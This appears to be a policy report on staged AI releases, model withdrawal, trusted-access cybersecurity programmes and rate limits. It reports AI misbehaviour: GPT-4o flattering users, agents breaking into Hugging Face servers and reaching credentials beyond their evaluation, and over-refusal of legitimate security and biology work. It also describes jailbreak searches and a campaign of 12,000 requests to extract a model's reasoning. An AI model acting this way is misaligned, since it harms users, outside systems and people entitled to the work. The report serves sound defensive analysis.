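The simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate would occur about 5,000 times a day. A first week of rollout with no observed faults would leave a similar number possible. Simulation can therefore replace much of the testing in a first stage without exposing anyone, but later stages are still needed.

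AI agents are harder to simulate because they change things outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees with an unreleased model, and had a second model imitate the tools' responses so that the first couldn't damage anything real. When the second model had enough background information, such as a copy of the original code, another model could hardly tell the imitation from the real thing. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar screen for customer-service agents. It runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught several faulty tool calls, but it doesn't test what happens after an agent changes a customer's record, which only a live stage can do.

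### GPT-2, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. This gave OpenAI and outside researchers nine months to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. But anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn one if they had found something alarming. It also did not fully control the timing, because two other researchers published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

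The developer of a hosted model can release it in stages and withdraw it if problems appear, but these safeguards work only if the developer measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update did well on the standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody was testing specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

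A larger trial would probably not have helped. The fault wasn't rare, and a few thousand conversations would have been enough for anyone looking for it. But OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also added to the model's training as a new reward. People tend to like agreement, so the harm looked like success in the trial's results. In the earlier arithmetic, the share of cases noticed was close to zero, and more conversations could not have made up for that.

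OpenAI started rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Since then, it has added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when trial results look good.

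GPT-5.6 Sol's rollout was unusual because the US government requested its first stage. OpenAI opened the new flagship model to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026. Officials had approved each of the roughly 20 organisations by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The officials were concerned about cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the model had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself, and so was below the company's Critical tier. The company added that it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders.

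The preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards got in the way of honest work. Twenty trusted organisations can show this well, but they reveal very little about misuse because almost none of them are likely to be malicious. To study misuse, OpenAI relied on hired testers, who kept working during the preview, and on more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for general ways around the safeguards.

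The wider release came 13 days later, on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it followed extra testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and meetings between officials and OpenAI's technical staff. Axios did not report what the tests found. It also quoted a White House official who denied that the government had cleared anything, since a June executive order had made such testing voluntary and the timing was up to the company. It is therefore unclear who decided to widen the release, and outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind that decision.

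The next step was also very large, taking GPT-5.6 from about 20 organisations to ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. OpenAI expected this rollout to take about 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). That is long enough to detect overloaded servers but probably too short to detect much else, since OpenAI needed two days after the full GPT-4o rollout to recognise a common and highly visible fault.

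### Correcting or withdrawing a model

A developer that finds a problem has milder options than switching the model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts them into five groups. The last column of the table below shows which part of the base case each group mainly changes.

| Correction | Examples | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only an approved list | Number of users, malicious share |
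| Access frequency limits | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Attempts per user, number of users |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter answers, stop users from retraining the model | Chance of success per attempt |
| Use-case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, cut off web browsing and other tools | Mainly harm per success |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off, bar its return until an independent review | All of them |

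A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario described by O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some use the agents for political sabotage. The company restores the old limit for several months while it tracks down the culprits, exempting only customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services.

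Exceptions to a shutdown can become a weak point. In another scenario, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters faster than its developer can fix them. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and shuts it down for everyone.

Developers have to do most of the work before an incident. O'Brien and colleagues want them to decide in advance what will trigger each correction and who has the authority to order it. They also want customers to have a fallback, and contracts to allow the developer to interrupt the service. Some corrections should probably trigger automatically, because an automated system can fail faster than people can decide how to respond. A person still needs to be able to act when the automatic trigger misses something.

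The GPT-4o case shows in some detail how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company didn't want to break something else by hurrying, and free users got the old version back before paying users. The faulty version was in general use for about four days, and for roughly half of that time OpenAI hadn't yet recognised the problem.

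A one-day rollback is short compared with a car recall, but at this scale many harms can still occur during it. Suppose a harm occurs once per million conversations, and a company moves a billion conversations a day back to the old version at a steady pace over 24 hours. About 500 more cases will occur during the rollback. The quick change to the instructions is valuable even when it only partly works, because it can prevent some of these cases.

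OpenAI also had a good earlier version to go back to. When a developer withdraws a model without a replacement, customers lose the service, so the pressure to keep a model available grows as more businesses depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had come to rely on either, and worry that companies will be slower to pull models built into many other products. A company that acts alone also risks losing customers to less careful rivals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulation or industry standards to offset that risk.

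A later case partly eases this worry. In June 2026, Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after release to comply with a US directive, ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). This shows that a major developer can withdraw its flagship models quickly when it has to. The evidence is limited, though, because the models were only days old and a developer following a government order doesn't have to fear acting alone.

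### Internal use as the first stage

A model's first users are its developer's own staff, and it can seriously harm outsiders even at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation. CyberScoop reported that the main model behind the attack was a research system that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also reached credentials and some internal data.

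The main model had no public users, but counting public users is the wrong way to measure exposure at this stage. A few researchers can run a great many agents, and what those agents can reach matters more than who runs them. Vetting a small first group of users guards against misuse, but it doesn't help here because no malicious user was involved.

The usual steps of a stage largely apply to internal use. The developer chooses which staff may run the model and in what environment, watches what the agents do, and sets a rule for stopping. To enlarge the stage, it adds running copies of the model, network access and credentials as well as people. OpenAI seems to have fallen short on the stopping rule, because it conceded in its technical report on the attack that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta also said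 their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

OpenAI then slowed down its next model, Astra, which had not been involved in the attack. In August it restricted Astra's internal use because of tests of what the model could do. The restrictions still resembled a smaller first stage of a rollout, because OpenAI isolated the test environments and limited the networks and tools the model could reach. Axios reported that in late August the company was still holding back Astra's release while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

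OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's internal deployment and another on forecasting misaligned behaviour by replaying the coding work of OpenAI's staff. Simulation suits this stage well because, if an agent tries to break into a server that another model is imitating, the developer sees the attempt and no real server is at risk.

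## Trusted-access programmes

A developer that releases a model in stages usually intends to reach everyone eventually, but a trusted-access programme may permanently reserve some of the model's abilities for vetted users. Most of these programmes are for cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. Refusing all such requests would also stop defenders, so the developer tries to find out who is asking.

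### From application to removal

The steps are clearest in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took its present form on October 6, 2026. For an organisation, an administrator applies through a web portal and gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. An individual shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

Applicants then describe their security work. Those who want to simulate attacks have to show that this is their job. A testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, work contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check for itself, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Approval covers security work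 on the applicant's own systems, but a firm needs separate permission to use the model for its customers.

Every organisation must also confirm that it secures its accounts with multi-factor login and replaces its API keys, the passwords that let software reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, which a fake website can't trick someone into giving away. Organisations on the higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's system enforces the API key rule, but the company appears to take applicants' word on background checks.

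Once a large organisation is approved, its administrator chooses which staff get access, and Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for them. Its biology safeguards stay in place. Some uses, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline, remain off limits to everyone.

Anthropic normally stores the prompts and answers so that automated systems can flag suspicious work and staff can review it. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that puts too many people on a higher tier loses access for all of them until it is back under the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

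### Vetted users in the base case

Suppose the developer in the base case vets 5,000 of its 10 million users and gives them a version with almost no safeguards. If one vetted user in a million is malicious, the expected number of malicious users in the group is 0.005. Even if every attempt succeeds, the chance that anyone in the group misuses the model is 0.5%.

Most of that reduction comes from the small size of the group. The public includes 100 malicious users, 20,000 times the number expected in the vetted group. Cutting the number of users accounts for a factor of 2,000, and vetting for the other factor of ten. If the developer picked 5,000 people at random without vetting them, the chance of including a malicious one would still be only about 5%.

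But applicants aren't a random sample, because attackers have good reason to apply. If all 100 malicious users applied, each could have no more than a one in 20,000 chance of getting in if the expected number admitted were to stay at 0.005. Checks that stopped 99% of them would admit one on average, with a 63% chance of admitting at least one. Assuming only one malicious user in a million is therefore very demanding for a programme that anyone can apply to. The assumption is more plausible for a list that the developer draws up itself, since attackers can't put themselves forward.

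Vetting 5,000 people also does not directly restrict malicious users who stay on the public version, but it lets the developer tighten the public safeguards without cutting off honest experts. If those tighter safeguards cut each attempt's chance of success tenfold, the public's expected successes would fall from 63 to 9.5, and the vetted group would add at most 0.005.

All of this assumes that each account is used by the person the developer vetted. One stolen account puts a malicious user in the group, where the developer had expected an average of 0.005 malicious users. If every attempt at misuse still succeeds, the chance of misuse rises from 0.5% to 100%.

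Account theft can be rare and still be a bigger risk than malicious applicants. If thieves take over one account in 10,000 each year, a group of 5,000 can expect 0.5 thefts a year, and the chance of at least one is 39%. Login protection that stopped 99% of those thefts would cut the expected number to 0.005, the same as the expected number of malicious members. The chance of misuse from either source would then be about 1%. On these numbers, a developer that already has a decent identity check would gain more from hardware keys than from a stricter check.

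Sharing a login undoes the vetting, as theft does. If each of the 5,000 vetted users lent their login to one unvetted colleague, and those colleagues were no more honest than the general public, the chance that at least one person with access was malicious would rise from 0.5% to about 5%.

Monitoring is less effective against a thief with trusted access than against one using the public version, because someone who faces almost no safeguards may succeed before staff can close the account.

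### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its trusted-access programme with a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions in cybersecurity work, and a few invited organisations could use more permissive models. OpenAI expected other developers, including those that release open weights, to offer similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to have them first.

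On April 14, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work, for the highest tiers. The model could analyse compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software ships, without the source code.

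OpenAI warned that it might restrict these models where it couldn't see how people used them. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts. Others reach the models through another company's platform, so OpenAI knows less about who they are and what they want. In both cases, OpenAI has to rely more on the initial vetting, because it can't easily remove a user for abuse it doesn't see.

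OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May 7. The general public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised simulated attacks.

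OpenAI demonstrated the difference between the access levels with a publicly known flaw. The standard version refused to write code to exploit it, while the verified defenders' version wrote a working demonstration. When testers asked for an attack on a live target, the defenders' version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and broke into a test service. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so the levels differed much more in which requests the model would refuse than in its capabilities. An updated version in June scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 at reproducing known flaws, 85.6% against 81.8%, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

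From June 1, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had it. OpenAI later tightened the rule for individuals, requiring hardware security keys on all their accounts in the programme from September 1.

In August 2026, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*). For Blue users, OpenAI removed the system that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the refusals trained into the model. Red users could also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better on some advanced tasks. On a test of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

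These figures can help OpenAI decide how strict the vetting should be. An attacker who gets into Blue gains almost nothing on the riskiest requests, so OpenAI can reasonably admit many people after fairly light checks. An attacker in Red would meet very few refusals. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, where it should make the most difference.

The programme has also been too restrictive. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the requests in the same test, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

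By September 3, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A week later, OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government body for Blue.

OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest models. As of November 30, it kept standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users and loosened them only under Red, which individuals can't apply for. An organisation needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialist model. Approved users also have to switch on the looser safeguards, so that they don't accidentally do unrelated work without the usual protections.

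### Project Glasswing, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. On April 7, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The organisations would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

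Reports give the number of organisations as either 40 or 50. Anthropic listed 12 launch partners, including itself, and over 40 other organisations. The 11 outside partners and just over 40 others add up to the "roughly 50" that Anthropic later cited. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* gave the number as about 40, which probably excludes the launch partners.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new member organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic didn't name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program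 to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

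About 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic could use Mythos 5, while anyone willing to pay could use Fable 5. A capability tier based on what the underlying model can do would treat the two versions alike despite this difference in exposure. OpenAI made a similar split in access when it released Astra in September.

Restricting Mythos 5 to a short list of users limits exposure to its most dangerous abilities only as long as Fable 5's classifiers work, because a user who gets past them has the abilities of Mythos 5 without being vetted. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them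 slow and costly enough to catch before people use them widely.

Anthropic has widened access to its programme considerably since June. In October it replaced the single list with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the most permissive one. All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher who passes an identity check can now use one. Anthropic aims to decide such researchers' applications within two days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version available to vetted users in November, which uses the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

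Over the same months, OpenAI added restrictions at the top of its programme, and the two companies now have fairly similar systems.

| Access in November 2026 | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced vulnerability research and authorised simulated attacks |
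| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval | Specialist cybersecurity work |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 people each | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 people each | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

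The programmes differ in their lowest tiers. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model, with safeguards adjusted to the tier, whereas OpenAI's no longer loosens any safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

### Biology programmes

Both companies have been slower to open access for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Applicants for its trusted access to biology research must also have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits its mission.

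When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It planned to give a few researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. In August, Anthropic was still redirecting requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. In September, its Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). By November, life science researchers could apply to join.

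The extra caution makes sense because a 0.5% chance of misuse may be acceptable when the likely result is a break-in at one company, but is much harder to accept when the result could be an epidemic. Requiring an affiliation also gives the developer an institution to call if something looks wrong. But honest biologists have spent months using a weaker model for the work in which the stronger one would help most.

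Keeping the two fields separate also limits what someone can do with a stolen account. A thief who takes over an account approved for cybersecurity still faces the biology safeguards. The planned biology version of Fable 5 kept its cybersecurity safeguards for a similar reason.

### Unauthorised access and other failures

The clearest known failure happened on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview that day, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. They had used it regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) relayed that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group still had access at the time of the report.

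Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, says Anthropic has since reported revoking the access and has no other concerns about access control.

No one has reported any damage, apparently because the intruders chose not to cause any. They had two weeks with a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and Anthropic's vetting of some 50 organisations did not limit what they did with it. The wording of Anthropic's statement suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the access from the press rather than from its own monitoring. A developer estimating exposure should therefore count the contractors and suppliers who can reach a model, as well as its approved customers.

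Vetted users can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards raise the risk from the model's misbehaviour as well as from misuse. It recommends that defenders run these models in isolated environments and has encouraged them to use a mode that checks risky actions before the model carries them out.

Defenders can also lose a tool they depend on. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June frustrated its security customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

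### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Neither company's description of its programmes gives the number of accounts removed or an estimate of the misuse prevented. Both companies have published figures on software flaws, which show some of the benefit of trusted access but do not measure how well the vetting works.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in the project's first weeks. Fixing them was much slower. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's figures for open-source software, the freely shared code that many other products depend on. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%.

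The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared the 97 patches with the 10,000 flaws, which makes the result look worse than it was. The larger number includes flaws that partners found in their own software, while the 97 covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Even a 6% patch rate is low, although many maintainers had probably had little time to respond. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the lack of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust results whose details it wouldn't release. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is normal, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious the 10,000 were.

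OpenAI has had better results than Glasswing with open-source patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, for which OpenAI and its partners produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 of these, or about one for every four issues. Experts from the security firm Trail of Bits checked the findings and helped develop the fixes. This may explain much of the difference from Glasswing, although OpenAI's programme had also had more time by then.

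Defenders can get some of the benefit without trusted access. CyberScoop reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.8. This suggests that a defender outside the programme could already do a lot, and that by May the shortage was of people to check and apply fixes. It doesn't show that Opus was better than Mythos, because companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can fix a shared project.

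### Who should be admitted

Because Anthropic's original list had only a few dozen organisations, the company could talk to each of them, agree on security rules and concentrate on software that hundreds of millions of people rely on. A short list also avoids the flood of malicious applicants in the base case. But Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

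That many people would strain any vetting process. If 300,000 users had the permissive version in the base case, and one in a million were malicious, the chance of at least one malicious user would be 26%, up from 0.5% with 5,000 users. To get the chance back to 0.5%, the developer would have to cut the malicious share to about one in 60 million, and checking passports and business records could not plausibly achieve that.

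OpenAI objected to short lists from the start. Its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that no one should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". The company argued that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate, and that clear criteria and automated identity checks would be fairer. But OpenAI still has to choose who gets access. It first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and it now considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which an identity check cannot establish.

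Small defenders have the most to lose from a strict system. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A large bank can do that, but a rural water company probably can't. Security firms with access could also build products that their competitors can't match. Axios pointed out that selective access lets the two AI companies earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from the public, so their commercial interests don't necessarily favour widening access quickly.

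Both companies have responded with financial support. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits and later set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. Credits help with the price, but a small team still has to get through the application and find someone to act on the results.

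A more promising answer is to give small defenders the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or an alert. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack. OpenAI's partners have announced more than 35 products and services using its cyber models. This approach reduces the number of people who can direct the model much more than the number who benefit from it. A list of unpatched flaws would also help an attacker, so the provider still has to check that customers are scanning their own code.

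Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring, because a security team's prompts can contain confidential code and details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic normally keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, and anyone who broke into that store could find flaws to exploit. Anthropic says it logs staff access, doesn't train models on the data and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some customers with existing exemptions can use the programme without the usual retention, even though they may be doing some of the most sensitive work.

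Even if the companies solved the privacy problem, they would still decide who gets access. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and applicants it rejects can only reapply to Anthropic. It reviews Specialized Access with the US government, which adds a second opinion but also gives one government influence over who can test critical systems in other countries. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could at least hear appeals from defenders a company had rejected. Another proposal is for regulators to run the access tiers.

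For now, the best arrangement is probably to admit users broadly, and largely automatically, to tiers that still refuse the riskiest requests, and to keep a short list of users for the models that refuse almost nothing. OpenAI's figures of 2% for Blue and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest that the two can be separated quite clearly. How long the list should stay short depends on how soon other companies have comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once attackers can get similar help elsewhere, keeping a small hospital off the list will do little to stop them and will leave the hospital with weaker tools.

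## Rate limits and usage caps

Rate limits and usage caps restrict how much each user can do with a model, whereas vetting restricts who can use it. The limits and caps usually apply to everyone. A rate limit sets the maximum number of requests per unit of time, such as 20 a minute, while a usage cap sets the maximum total for an account or a longer period. In the base case, each malicious user makes 1,000 attempts. A cap reduces that number, and a rate limit mostly spreads the attempts over more time.

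### The token bucket

Many online services enforce rate limits with a method called the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Every request uses up one token, and if the bucket is empty, the server rejects the request or makes it wait. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost, so someone who stays away for a week can't save up a week's worth of requests. (These tokens are permits, not the pieces of text that language models process, which are also called tokens.)

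Suppose a bucket holds 20 tokens and gains one every three seconds.

| Time | Tokens in the bucket | Requests sent | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 14 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The most that an account can do in any period is:

maximum requests = bucket size + refill rate × time

This limit is nominally 20 requests a minute, but someone who starts with a full bucket can make up to 40 in the first minute and 28,820 over a day. A malicious user in the base case could make all 1,000 attempts in 49 minutes, so a limit like this protects the servers from sudden bursts but does almost nothing to prevent misuse.

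A much slower refill gives the developer time to react. In the earlier example, monitoring caught one failed attempt in a hundred. Suppose staff then need a day to close the account. Without a rate limit, an attacker with a fast program can finish all 1,000 attempts within that day, and expected successes stay at about 63. If each account can make only 50 attempts a day, expected successes fall to about 14, as long as the attacker can't open another account.

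### What to count

The unit matters as much as the number. These are the main choices:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Per minute | Sudden bursts of automated requests |
| Per day or month | How much one account can produce, and how fast it can retry |
| Per conversation | How far one exchange can drift from its starting point |
| Per account, in total | The number of attempts before the user needs another account |
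| Per organisation | The combined use of all its staff and API keys |

A company with 500 accounts, each limited to 100 requests a day, could make 50,000 requests a day unless the organisation as a whole is also limited. If the only limit is organisation-wide, a single careless employee could use up everyone's allowance, so large customers often need both an account limit and an organisation limit.

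Counting requests is a poor way to limit AI agents, since one instruction can lead an agent to make thousands of requests. A developer can instead limit how many copies run at once, how long they run and how much they spend. For example, ten copies limited to four hours a day each can work at most 40 agent-hours a day, however many requests they make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, lists request limits and time limits on autonomous operation among the ways to contain a model. Such limits can reduce the damage from a misbehaving agent even after other safeguards have failed.

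Spending limits are easy to set, but they allow more use when prices fall. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, so a budget of $100 a day bought at most two million. That was less than half what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, so a customer who kept the same budget could run the newer model more than twice as much.

A limit can also determine whether agents are practical. In the sabotage scenario O'Brien and colleagues describe, the company's original hourly limit had forced agents to stop a few minutes into every hour.

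### Which harms grow with volume

Spam and mass fraud are the obvious targets for rate limits and usage caps, because each extra message can reach another victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep chatting.

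The instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the customer was paying for a deception, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would struggle to catch it. Message volume was a better clue, but only when added up across the operation, because the average persona sent about 36 messages a day, no more than a chatty person might. Under a cap of 50 messages per account per day, the studio would have needed about 3,400 accounts.

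Defeating safeguards by trial and error also takes many requests. Anthropic found that one AI company had sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's private reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. A cap on requests would have helped most during the testing, before the company knew which techniques worked.

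Emotional reliance on a chatbot builds up over hours of conversation, so the relevant limit is on how much time each person spends with it. Capping the total number of users limits how many people are at risk, but not how attached each of them becomes.

Some harms require very little use of a model. Anthropic found a customer who had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposal aimed to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it, but the same knowledge could help someone trying to preserve or enhance a virus's ability to evade the immune system. A daily cap low enough to prevent an hour's work would make the model nearly useless to everyone else, so for harms like this a developer has to rely on other safeguards and on vetting its users.

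### One person, many accounts

How well a usage cap works depends on how reliably the provider can link accounts to people. In the base case, a cap of 50 attempts reduces each malicious user's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to 4.9%, and the expected number who succeed from 63 to about five. But if every attacker has 20 accounts, each gets 1,000 attempts again and the expected number returns to 63.

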